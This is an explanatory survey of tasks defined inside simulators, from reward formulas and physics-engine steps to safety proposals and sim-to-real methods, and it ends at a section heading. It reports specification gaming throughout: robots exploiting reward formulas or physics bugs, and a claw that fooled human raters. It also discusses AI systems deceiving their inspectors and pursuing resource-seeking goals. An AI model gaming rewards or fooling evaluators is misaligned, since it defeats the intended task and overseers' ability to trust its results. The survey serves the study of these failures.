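# Tasks defined inside simulators, how AI systems exploit them, and what they leave out

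## What it means to define a task inside a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes how a system changes over time in response to actions or designs. Engineers use simulators to test aircraft, bridges and electricity grids before anyone builds them. AI researchers also use them to set goals. A programmer expresses the goal as a quantity the simulator can compute, such as the distance a simulated robot has covered, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that makes that quantity large. A goal like this is a simulator-defined objective, which means that how well a behaviour meets it is calculated from quantities inside the simulator, without a person judging each result.

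Much of modern robotics works this way. Collecting data on real robots takes expensive hardware and human attention, while current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, as the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) explains.

### One robot, two ways of judging it

Half Cheetah is a standard small example. It belongs to Gymnasium, a widely used collection of training tasks, and runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine, meaning a hand-written simulator of bodies, forces and contacts. The specification in the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation is short. The robot is a flat, two-dimensional figure with nine body parts and eight joints, and the learning algorithm drives six of the joints. Every 0.05 seconds of simulated time it chooses six torques (twisting forces), each between −1 and 1, and receives a score:

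reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

Forward speed is the distance the robot's front tip moved during the interval, divided by 0.05 seconds. If the tip advances 10 centimetres, the speed is 2 metres per second. If all six torques are 0.5, their squares add up to 1.5 and the penalty is 0.15, which is subtracted from the speed to give a reward of 1.85. The episode ends after 1,000 choices of torques, or 50 simulated seconds. The formula does not include posture, so a cheetah that slid along on its back at the same speed, with the same torques, would earn the same reward.

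A person could judge the running instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained robots from the same family of tasks in the same engine, but hid the formula from the learning algorithm. A rater watched two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one. The written instruction for the cheetah was that "the robot should move to the right as fast as possible". A neural network learned to predict the raters' choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip, and the algorithm maximised the predicted reward. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the original formulas across eight robotics tasks.

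The physics is the same in both cases, but a programmer makes a judgement once, when writing the formula, while a rater makes hundreds when looking at clips. The formula and the rater also use different information. A rater cannot see torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their tasks.

A reward formula can rank behaviour differently from the person who wrote it. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025), the researcher who wrote the reward formula for a drone's looping manoeuvre also compared clips of it, producing 1,000 labels in 4 hours 43 minutes of labelling and training. Excluding ties, the researcher preferred the clip with the higher formula score 60.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Merk and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the formula, since smoothness and timing are hard to score at each instant.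 That is plausible, but only one person labelled the clips, and Merk and colleagues concede that an observer cannot see energy use or rates of rotation, which a formula can include.

### The parts of the problem

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that learn from a numerical score by trial and error, has a standard vocabulary for such tasks. The definitions here follow Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

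- The **state**, s, is the information from which the next moment follows.
- An **action**, a, is what the learner does at one step.
- The **transition model**, p(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s.
- The **reward**, R(s, a), is the score for one step.
- A **policy**, π, is the rule by which the learner chooses actions.

A policy that grabs reward now may forfeit more of it later, so the learner has to add up rewards over time. It does this with a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which shrinks each later reward a little more. The value of a policy from a starting state is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

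V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over any randomness. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the learner gains by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the present step's reward would count. As a rule of thumb, a learner with discount factor γ has a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Christiano and colleagues used 0.995 for their robots, which gives a horizon of 200 steps, or ten simulated seconds at Half Cheetah's default interval.

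| Part | In Half Cheetah | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| State | Nine positions and nine velocities | The simulator |
| Transition model | 0.05 seconds of computed physics | The simulator, given a body the designer chose |
| Action | Six torques | The designer |
| Observation | 17 of the 18 state numbers | The designer |
| Reward | Speed minus torque penalty | The designer writes the formula; the simulator fills in the numbers |
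| Discount factor | For example 0.995 | The designer |
| Policy | A rule from 17 numbers to six torques | The optimiser |

An optimiser is any process that searches for high scores, such as reinforcement learning, evolution, or a language model that revises its own designs. The observation is the part of the state that the policy receives. By default, the observation in Half Cheetah leaves out only one number from the full state, the robot's forward position. The policy therefore does not receive the distance the robot has run, although the reward depends on it.

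The value formula depends implicitly on the transition model, because it averages over the futures that model produces. A policy's value in the simulator can therefore differ from its value in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and the resulting difference in a policy's score the performance gap. Training in simulation raises the simulated score, but whether the real score also rises depends on how the policy earned its reward.

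### One time step of a physics engine

MuJoCo's guide *Simulation* describes the engine's main loop as two operations, computing the accelerations and then integrating them over a short interval. A fuller account, MuJoCo's *Computation*, divides the loop into 26 stages grouped into five steps.

1. **Locate the bodies.** From the joint angles the engine calculates where every part is and how it is oriented. It also computes the inertia matrix M, which describes how strongly the mechanism resists acceleration in each joint.
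2. **Detect contacts.** A coarse search finds pairs of shapes that might be touching, and a finer one produces the list of active contacts.
3. **Compute the known forces.** These include the motor torques, springs and damping (together τ), and the effects of gravity and rotation (c).
4. **Solve for the contact forces.** The engine first works out how the bodies would accelerate if nothing touched. A numerical solver then finds the contact forces f that keep feet from sinking through floors, and the engine corrects the accelerations.
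5. **Integrate.** The new velocity is the old velocity plus acceleration times the time step h. The new position is the old position plus the new velocity times h.

Steps 3 and 4 use one equation of motion, M·v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf, where v̇ is the acceleration and Jᵀ converts contact forces into forces on the joints. For each action, Half Cheetah runs the cycle five times with h = 0.01 seconds. The task's code then subtracts the old forward position from the new one and divides by 0.05 seconds to get the "forward speed" used in the reward.

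Every step involves a choice that another engine or user could make differently. Calculating exact contact between hard surfaces with friction can require a great deal of computation in the worst case, so MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft and lets bodies overlap a little. Its developers argue that this suits real robots, whose contacting parts are often soft, and they consider hard and soft models both approximations with their own strengths. For collisions, MuJoCo replaces a mesh with its convex hull, the shape a tight wrapping would make, so a cup behaves as if it were filled in unless the user builds it from several convex pieces. Newton, another physics engine, lets users choose between MuJoCo's collision detection and its own, according to its *MuJoCo Integration* documentation.

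A simulated task also depends on how the engine calculates motion over time. MuJoCo's developers provide a complicated pendulum whose simulated motion quickly becomes unstable under two of the available integration methods, loses energy under a third, and conserves energy well under a fourth. Too long a time step also makes a simulation unstable. The same state and actions always lead to the same next state within one version of the engine on one type of computer, but trajectories are likely to diverge across versions or operating systems because contact magnifies tiny numerical differences. A policy's score in simulation therefore depends partly on the particular build of the engine and its settings.

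### Reward errors and environment errors

A specification can go wrong in the reward formula or in the environment where the simulator evaluates it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give an example of each in *Specification gaming*, their term for behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the result its designers intended. In the first example, the physics was fine but the formula described the wrong thing. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block over. In the second, the simulated physics permitted a movement the designer had not foreseen. A simulated figure that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

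*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such incidents, draws the same distinction and matches each kind of fault to a repair. Designers correct a faulty reward by changing what earns points, and a faulty environment by fixing a bug or adding a constraint that everyone had taken for granted. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment jointly specify the task.

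The optimiser responds only to the sum of discounted rewards, and a designer can often change that sum in the same way through either the environment or the reward. For example, the common rule that an episode ends when the robot falls belongs to the environment but can act like part of the reward. If a standing robot earns 1 point per step with γ = 0.99, its future points are worth up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so ending the episode amounts to a penalty of about 100 points for falling. If the robot instead lost a point per step, the same rule would reward it for falling as soon as possible. Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to make human feedback the only source of guidance. Ending episodes at a fall revealed information about the task even with the reward hidden, so they replaced the stopping rule with a penalty, which moved that information from the environment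 into the reward.

Many simulator settings both describe a body or its world and reflect the designer's view of how that body should move. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) found in *Learning to Locomote* that results in simulated walking depend heavily on choices such as the starting positions, the number of decisions per second, the stopping rule and the limits on torque. A designer who dislikes violent movements can penalise large torques or make them impossible. A designer who adapts one of Gymnasium's walking tasks to a new robot must set a range of heights at which the robot counts as "healthy". The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* guide gives 0.48 to 0.68 as an example for one four-legged robot.

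Some faults arise from how the reward and the simulator interact, even when the reward formula and the physics are both correct. When MuJoCo finishes a step, it has updated the joint positions, but quantities derived from them, such as the location of a foot, still describe the previous moment until the user asks for a fresh calculation. A reward computed from the foot's location at that point is one step out of date.

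Repairs can also involve both the simulator and the task. In a hide-and-seek game that Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders won by running away forever across an endless floor, so the researchers added walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. The distinction still matters because a penalty protects only the task that includes it, while a correction to the engine protects every task that runs on it.

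### Three kinds of simulator

People chose the equations and wrote the code for the MuJoCo and Newton physics engines, so a programmer who finds odd behaviour can usually trace it to a line of code, a setting or a known approximation.

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what happens next after training on recorded experience. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes current versions that learn from images and video, often at internet scale. Dharna and colleagues describe an early and much smaller example, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 model of the video game Doom. One network compressed each frame of the game into a short code, a second predicted the next code, and a small controller then learned to play entirely inside the predictions. Such a model reproduces what tended to follow in the recordings and contains no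 rule for how a fireball flies. Its errors are worst in situations that the recordings seldom covered.

Scientific and engineering solvers compute the behaviour of a specialised system from established equations. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) deals with one example, optimal power flow, which means choosing the output of the generators on an electricity grid so that costs are low and no line or voltage exceeds its limits. The optimiser submits a complete set of proposed settings, without needing a sequence of time steps. A standard power-flow solver then finds the voltages and currents that satisfy the circuit equations, and the score is calculated from the cost and any violated limits. This kind of steady-state calculation omits the transition from one setting to the next, including how fast a real generator can change its output.

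Simulators often mix these kinds. Merk and colleagues trained their drone in a simulator that combined hand-written flight equations with thrust corrections derived from data.

### Four views

An exploit is a behaviour or design whose score depends on an error or omission in the simulator. Much of the disagreement over simulator-defined objectives concerns what exploits reveal. One view is that letting a simulator decide success avoids relying on fallible human judges, such as the raters who were fooled when a simulated claw hovered between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. Engineers who build and use simulators often treat exploits as defects they can remove, and Aljalbout and colleagues add that a policy can transfer to a real robot without an exact copy of reality. A more pessimistic view is that a strong enough optimiser can exploit any incomplete simulator because, as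 Krakovna and colleagues argue, the bugs are symptoms of a failure of abstraction. Another view is that a simulator contains its makers' judgements about what matters, since somebody had to decide what to leave out.

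## The case for letting a simulator decide success

People who judge an AI system's work make mistakes, and a system that has learned what they like can exploit those mistakes. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) start from this worry and call for more work on building advanced AI without human models, meaning representations of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. A reward computed from simulated distances and forces does not need a human model like the network that Christiano and colleagues trained to predict raters' choices.

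Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggest that some safety methods built around human feedback might still work if "a purely algorithmic, independent system" replaced the human raters. They were not writing about physics engines in particular, but a simulator is an obvious candidate. They also expect an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video.

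### Independent audits

In their main example, engineers have built a very capable general-purpose AI and want it to design mass transit for a new city. They are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, on data about an invented city, and then on stranger invented cities to see how it copes with unfamiliar conditions. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The engineers must then decide whether to run the system on the real city's data and build what it proposes.

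Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends heavily on whether the system uses a human model. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures we use to estimate it, such as approval after a limited look. A system that optimises using a human model will produce designs that suit partly the city and partly the people approving them. Where the two conflict, inspection is a poor check, because the inspectors apply the same judgement the system already optimised for. A system without a human model has no direct way to aim at approval, so if its design looks good, that is better evidence that the design is good.

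The argument is about how likely a design is to be good, given that inspectors approved it. In an invented example, half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. If bad designs pass only by luck, 10% of the time, then out of 100 designs the inspectors approve 45 good ones and 5 bad ones, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what inspectors look for, and its bad designs pass 80% of the time. The inspectors, though just as careful, approve 40 bad designs along with the 45 good ones, and the chance that an approved design is good drops to 53%.

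Kumar and Garrabrant put the same point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the audit, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to an exam, where the more a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the more the mark reflects skill at passing exams rather than knowledge of the subject.

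The calculation above holds the share of good designs fixed, which favors the argument, because knowing what passengers want should also help a system design better transit. In the example, though, the human model would have to raise the share of good designs from 50% to about 89% before an approved design was as trustworthy as an approved design from the system without the model.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an audit also loses some of its independence through repeated use. When inspectors reject a flawed design, the engineers debug the system and try again, which favours versions whose flaws the inspectors miss. With the 10% error rate above, and independent errors, inspectors would have a 65% chance of passing at least one of ten bad designs. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than that in a training loop, because a team has far fewer rounds of debugging than an optimiser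 has steps. That seems right, but the same pressure applies to simulators. If engineers patch a simulator whenever they see strange behaviour, the surviving exploits will tend to be those that look normal.

### Bugs

In their other main argument, Kumar and Garrabrant assume that the theory behind a system is sound but somebody implements it badly. A system's behaviour depends on the information it has learned, and a bug changes that dependence in unplanned ways. When this happens, they would rather that information had little to do with human preferences.

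Their toy example is a wrong sign in the objective of a system that was meant for one limited task but ends up maximising some quantity without limit. If the quantity concerns abstract puzzles, the error makes the system bad at puzzles, but if it represents what people value, the system works against them. Good psychological models bring a related danger, because a system that can predict people's reactions can also predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A system that accurately represents human values and tries to satisfy them also creates a security problem, because outsiders can influence it by threatening what people value.

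Two more of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns depend on the idea that modelling people may mean simulating something like a person. A detailed enough simulation might itself be able to suffer, and predicting goal-directed people might create goal-directed subsystems. They think the added risk from such subsystems is small.

This claim covers only the worst outcomes, and many ordinary accidents are still possible. If a programmer reversed the sign of the penalty for overloaded lines in the electricity-grid task, the optimiser would search for overloads, and the system could cause people to lose power even though it contained no information about them.

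### Rewards that come from consequences

Human judgement may also limit how capable a system becomes. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to human prejudgement, their term for an expert rating an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the environment. For example, an agent looking for a stronger material could receive a reward based on the tensile strength and stiffness that a materials simulator computes.

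Proponents' best evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, began with around 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, and became the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

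In chess and formal mathematics, however, the program that keeps score applies the actual rules of the task, so there is no reality gap. A materials simulator only approximates how a real sample behaves. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the difference when they write that agents from this tradition "did not leap the gap" between closed problems with precise rewards and open-ended reality. They hope to cross it mostly with measurements from the real world, such as carbon dioxide levels or exam results, and less with better simulators.

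Human ratings may also have a higher ceiling than critics suggest, because a rater only has to recognise a good result, which is often easier than producing one. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that systems trained to win approval might come up with ideas no person would have had, but also with convincing ideas that turn out to be useless when tried. Grounded rewards have an advantage in the second case, provided the failure shows up soon and in something the reward measures.

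Silver and Sutton accept human information much more readily than Kumar and Garrabrant do. They count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because the person has eaten the cake. For a general assistant, they propose a neural network that selects and combines signals to fit the user's goal. A request to "improve my fitness" might produce a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the network over time. Such a network is a human model, so an assistant built this way would give up the independent audit, though it might get past the ceiling.

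Silver and Sutton present this as a way to find and correct misalignment with a small amount of human data. A reply published the same month, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts their forecast of the kind of AI that is coming, but strongly disputes that anyone already knows, even in outline, how to make it follow human commands or care about human welfare.

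### STEM AI

A stricter proposal keeps information about people out of the training data. In what Hubinger calls STEM AI, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect what a neural network is computing, to make sure that the model was not representing anything outside its sandbox. Hubinger cites Kumar and Garrabrant for the motivation, which is that a system without detailed models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick the people running it but could still be extremely useful for problems like protein folding or curing major diseases.

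Hubinger nevertheless doubts that the training objective would be safe if a model pursued it perfectly. The best possible problem-solver would probably have convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any task and could bring it into conflict with people. The sandbox is also an incomplete safeguard, since a model that considers only technical problems could build another model that considers other things. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from running any search for goals of its own, or make sure any such search looked no further than the immediate step. Hubinger hopes that leaving out human models would make either condition easier to enforce.

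STEM AI also could not help with research on aligning other AI systems, because its safety depends on it not thinking about people. Hubinger worries that it could speed up the development of advanced AI without making that AI safer. It was also unclear whether models confined to technical subjects could compete commercially. According to Silver and Sutton, the field largely moved instead towards language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, because those models could handle a far wider range of tasks. Even AlphaProof started from proofs that people had written.

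### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put the simulator at a different point in the process. Developers could train an AI however they liked, but would then need a mathematical guarantee about what it does. The group, which includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers can miss serious faults and conditions in use can differ from those in the test. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

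Their scheme has three components. The world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action, and how uncertain that prediction is. Engineers can write it by hand or build it with machine learning. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide.

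| Component | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model formally verified as a sound simplification of physical laws |
| Safety specification | The intuitions of a pool of human judges | A complete encoding of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

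These rankings reflect the view that formal models deserve more trust than human impressions. Roboticists often test across many randomly varied simulations, but this reaches only level 3 on a scale for verifiers that runs from 0 to 10, and Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of machines that make DNA to order. The specification would require the system to reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the system would have to show that the risk from each sequence it accepted was below a conservative limit. Nearly all the difficulty is in building that world model. They note that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity depends on facts about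 human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, after which further optimisation gains nothing. "Stay upright for 1,000 steps with a probability of at least 99.9%" would be such a specification. A typical reward has no such limit: in Half Cheetah, an agent can always score more by running faster, so the optimiser can always gain by finding another error in the physics that adds speed.

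#### What if the world model is wrong?

A proof about a model guarantees nothing about effects that the model gets wrong or leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible effects. Critics can object that the world is too complicated for anyone to meet this requirement, and Dalrymple and colleagues offer several replies.

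A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, then a policy proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 guarantees only a 37% chance of safety, while an error rate of 1 in 100,000 guarantees 99%. However, ε is hard to know. Engineers might measure it during ordinary operation, but the figure would not hold for a policy that steered into unusual states where the model is less accurate.

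Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would need to predict the world reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model could be buried in a neural network that nobody understands, and they doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that was both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest instead specifying a set of possible human behaviours and proving that the system is safe under all of them. For example, a model of a street could allow a pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, without predicting whether one will. This would require very little psychology, but a car that had to be safe in every such case might have to drive extremely slowly.

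Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and in a formal model these are at least written down where regulators and the public can challenge them. In case the model fails, they also propose monitors that would compare its predictions with what happens during use, and a backup system that would take over when the two didn't match. In a self-driving car, the backup would have to bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous.

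### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple launched *Safeguarded AI*, a programme to build these tools, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. The programme has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The original plan was to develop a "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI act only after verifying the AI's output, and to try it on problems such as energy networks and clinical trials. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only in this way.

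ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it cancelled an £18 million machine-learning project because general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, and many of the abilities the project was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, has replaced Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and later made cybersecurity the first application. It also dropped its planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, although the existing projects continue.

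ARIA's funding for applications now goes mainly to software and hardware security. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade systems correct, including code that runs on millions of Android devices, and it accepts new proposals on a rolling basis. Each team has to state its assumptions and the attacks it is defending against, and a separate team then tries to break the result. The theory groups in ARIA's *Funded projects*, some of which have finished, support this work by developing formal languages for world models, specifications and proofs.

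Software is a good place to start because a program's world model consists largely of the rules of its programming language and some assumptions about its inputs and attackers. Dalrymple expects an AI to have much more trouble gaming a proof checker than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. In an earlier American military research programme, testers spent a long time attacking real systems with formally verified components, including a crewed helicopter, and the components held up. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover.

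With proofs, fallible people would still decide what counts as success, but they would examine a specification instead of a long series of outputs. Ammann writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and people have to audit those carefully.

### What the view has to show

Suppose the engineers in the transit example let a simulator choose the design by calculating journey times, crowding and cost. The simulator would have to be accurate for the designs the optimiser proposes, which might look nothing like the networks its makers tested it on. It would also have to include anything that could make a design unacceptable. If it counted the minutes saved but ignored how many homes would be demolished, it could give its best score to a route through a crowded neighbourhood.

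Finally, the simulator would have to contain none of the human information it was meant to exclude. This is difficult for a transit system, which Kumar and Garrabrant admit is hard even to specify without modelling people. A simulator needs a forecast of who will travel, when and where, and the engineers can make that forecast more accurate only by adding more information about people.

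## The view that exploits are defects engineers can remove

Roboticists have dealt with simulator exploits since the 1990s, and most treat them as an engineering problem. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) tested a small four-legged robot whose gait depended on only two numbers. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates, to find the pair of numbers with which the robot travelled farthest in 10 seconds of simulation. Over ten runs, the winning gaits averaged 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 on the real robot.

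With so few numbers to vary, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four peaks of good performance, while the real one seemed to have only one that mattered. Mouret and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to slipping feet and to unstable gaits, which magnify small errors. But many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both maps, about as far as gaits that people had tuned by hand.

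The engineering view builds on that overlap. A simulator can be wrong in many places as long as the policies trained in it depend on the places where it is right. Aljalbout and colleagues outline current practice as a series of steps. Engineers first simulate every variable relevant to the application, then reduce the reality gap as far as they can and choose a training method that copes with the rest. They train the policy, test it on hardware, adjust the simulator and train again.

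### Minimal simulations

A very crude simulator can be enough if controllers cannot rely on its crude parts. Jakobi's *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (1997) divides a simulator into two parts. The base set contains the interactions that the task requires, such as how the wheels respond to motor signals. The implementation aspects are everything else the program needs to run but that has no basis in reality. For example, a designer may know only that a real sensor returns something between 0 and 13 when it faces a wall. The program still has to produce a number, and if it always produced 7, a controller could come to depend on that value.

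Jakobi's procedure has three steps.

1. Choose a base set that is sufficient for the task, and model it roughly.
2. Change every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next, so widely that the only workable strategy is to ignore it.
3. Change the base set slightly from trial to trial, so that controllers learn to tolerate its inaccuracies.

A controller's score is its average over several trials, so one that depends on an accident of a single trial does badly in the others. The changes have to come between trials, because controllers can also rely on noise that is always present. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues had added extra noise throughout every trial, and controllers evolved that used it. They scored well in simulation but failed on the robot.

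Jakobi tested the method on a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on its left or right, and had to turn towards the lamp's side at a T-junction. The simulation was about 300 lines of code and did not contain a T-junction. After the simulated robot had travelled a certain distance, the program turned it through 90 degrees and dropped it into the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Evolution took about four hours, and would have taken more than 17 months if every trial had run on the real robot. Jakobi ran one of the evolved controllers 60 times in real mazes of three widths, and it succeeded every time, even in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

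In a second experiment, a robot with a camera had to steer towards a white triangle and away from a white square under flickering lamps. The simulation specified only that the shapes looked bright and the walls looked darker, and gave the floor and ceiling unreliable values. Controllers that other researchers had evolved for this task directly on the robot were about 80% reliable in steady light but failed completely under the flickering lamps, while the controllers from the crude simulation worked.

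These results are strong, but they come from simple tasks whose sensors Jakobi understood well. If a simulation needs too much variation, no successful controller evolves. Jakobi also admits that the hardest part is identifying the implementation aspects, since many are accidental by-products of the modelling. Mouret and colleagues object that the method gives no general way to decide what to make noisy, and that it is hard to know how to add the noise for legged robots.

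### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification tries to remove errors by measuring them. An engineer picks some parameters θ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and records how the real robot moves under known commands. The engineer then replays the same commands in the simulator and adjusts θ until the simulated states match the recorded ones:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim(t; θ) − s_real(t)‖²

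Here T is the number of recorded moments. Aljalbout and colleagues report that this fit has repeatedly proved crucial for flying, walking and grasping robots, and that a recent trend is to repeat it with data from each round of hardware tests.

A close fit does not prove that the parameters are right. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where the resistance could come from the block's mass, from friction or from both. At a steady speed, a 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 resists with the same 3.9 newtons as a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. A policy that only pushes the block at that speed would work with either pair of values, but one that lifts it could fail badly if the mass is wrong. Statistical methods can return the whole range of parameter values that would explain the recordings, rather than a single estimate.

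If a simulator's equations have the wrong form, as when they treat a flexible arm as rigid, adjusting their parameters won't fix the problem. Engineers can then train a neural network on real data to correct the simulator's errors, and keep the hand-written physics for the rest.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy across many simulators. At the start of each episode the program draws a new set of parameters θ from a distribution p(θ) that the designer has chosen, and the learning algorithm maximises the average value:

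π* = the π that maximises E_θ∼p(θ) [ V(π; θ) ]

V(π; θ) is the value of policy π in the simulator with parameters θ, which can include masses, friction and delays, as well as lighting and surface textures for robots with cameras. An exploit that works at only one friction setting earns little on average across settings. The designer also no longer needs to find the real floor's exact friction, as long as the policy works across a range that includes it.

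Training a policy to maximise its average reward across simulated conditions can make it too cautious or let it accept rare failures, depending on how common each condition is. Suppose a robot can run at 3 metres per second or walk at 2, its reward is its speed, and running on a slippery floor makes it fall and earn nothing. If 40% of the simulated floors are slippery, running earns 1.8 on average and walking earns 2, so training produces a robot that walks, even if the only real floor it will cross has excellent grip. If 20% are slippery, running earns 2.4, so training produces a robot that runs, although it falls on one simulated floor in five.

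Excessive randomization can lower peak performance when a policy cannot tell which simulator it is in, as Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*. One solution is to give the policy a short history of its own movements so it can estimate how slippery the floor is and adjust. Another is to widen the randomization ranges gradually as the policy improves, one of several methods Aljalbout and colleagues list for choosing the ranges automatically.

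Randomization also does not correct an error that all the simulators share. If every simulated motor responds instantly, a policy can exploit that no matter how much the friction varies.

Engineers still rely heavily on the method. In *AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoid robots, the main failures during development came from motor and contact models and from policies too aggressive for real motors to follow. The developers addressed both with domain randomization and penalties on violent motion, and all five tasks, including standing up and dancing, then worked on real robots. They had no external motion-capture system, so they judged the transfer by watching the robots and did not measure how far each motion departed from the simulated one.

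### Adding transfer to the objective

Mouret and colleagues, whose quadruped clearly showed this gap, left the simulator unchanged and made the optimiser account for where the simulation is unreliable. Their transferability approach gives the search two objectives: the distance a gait covers in simulation and a prediction of how closely the real robot would follow the simulated path.

The algorithm based its predictions on a few hardware tests. It kept a population of 40 gaits for 200 generations, and every 20 generations it sent the gait that differed most from the others to the real robot and recorded the difference between the real and simulated paths. For an untested gait, it estimated this difference from the tested gaits most similar in distance covered, average body height and final heading. At the end, the researchers took the fastest gait whose predicted transfer was above a chosen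 threshold.

Predicting where a simulator fails can be much easier than repairing it. Correctly modeling how a foot bounces off the floor requires a lot of physics, but engineers might be able to avoid the problem with a simple rule that gaits with unrealistically high jumps do not transfer to a real robot.

The approach used about ten hardware tests per run and produced better real gaits than any alternative the researchers tried, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 tests. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found this way covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. The best possible gaits covered about 1.5 metres in either setting, so the method gave up some speed for predictability. The search was also unusually easy because it had two numbers to set and many good solutions.

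### Motors that are too good

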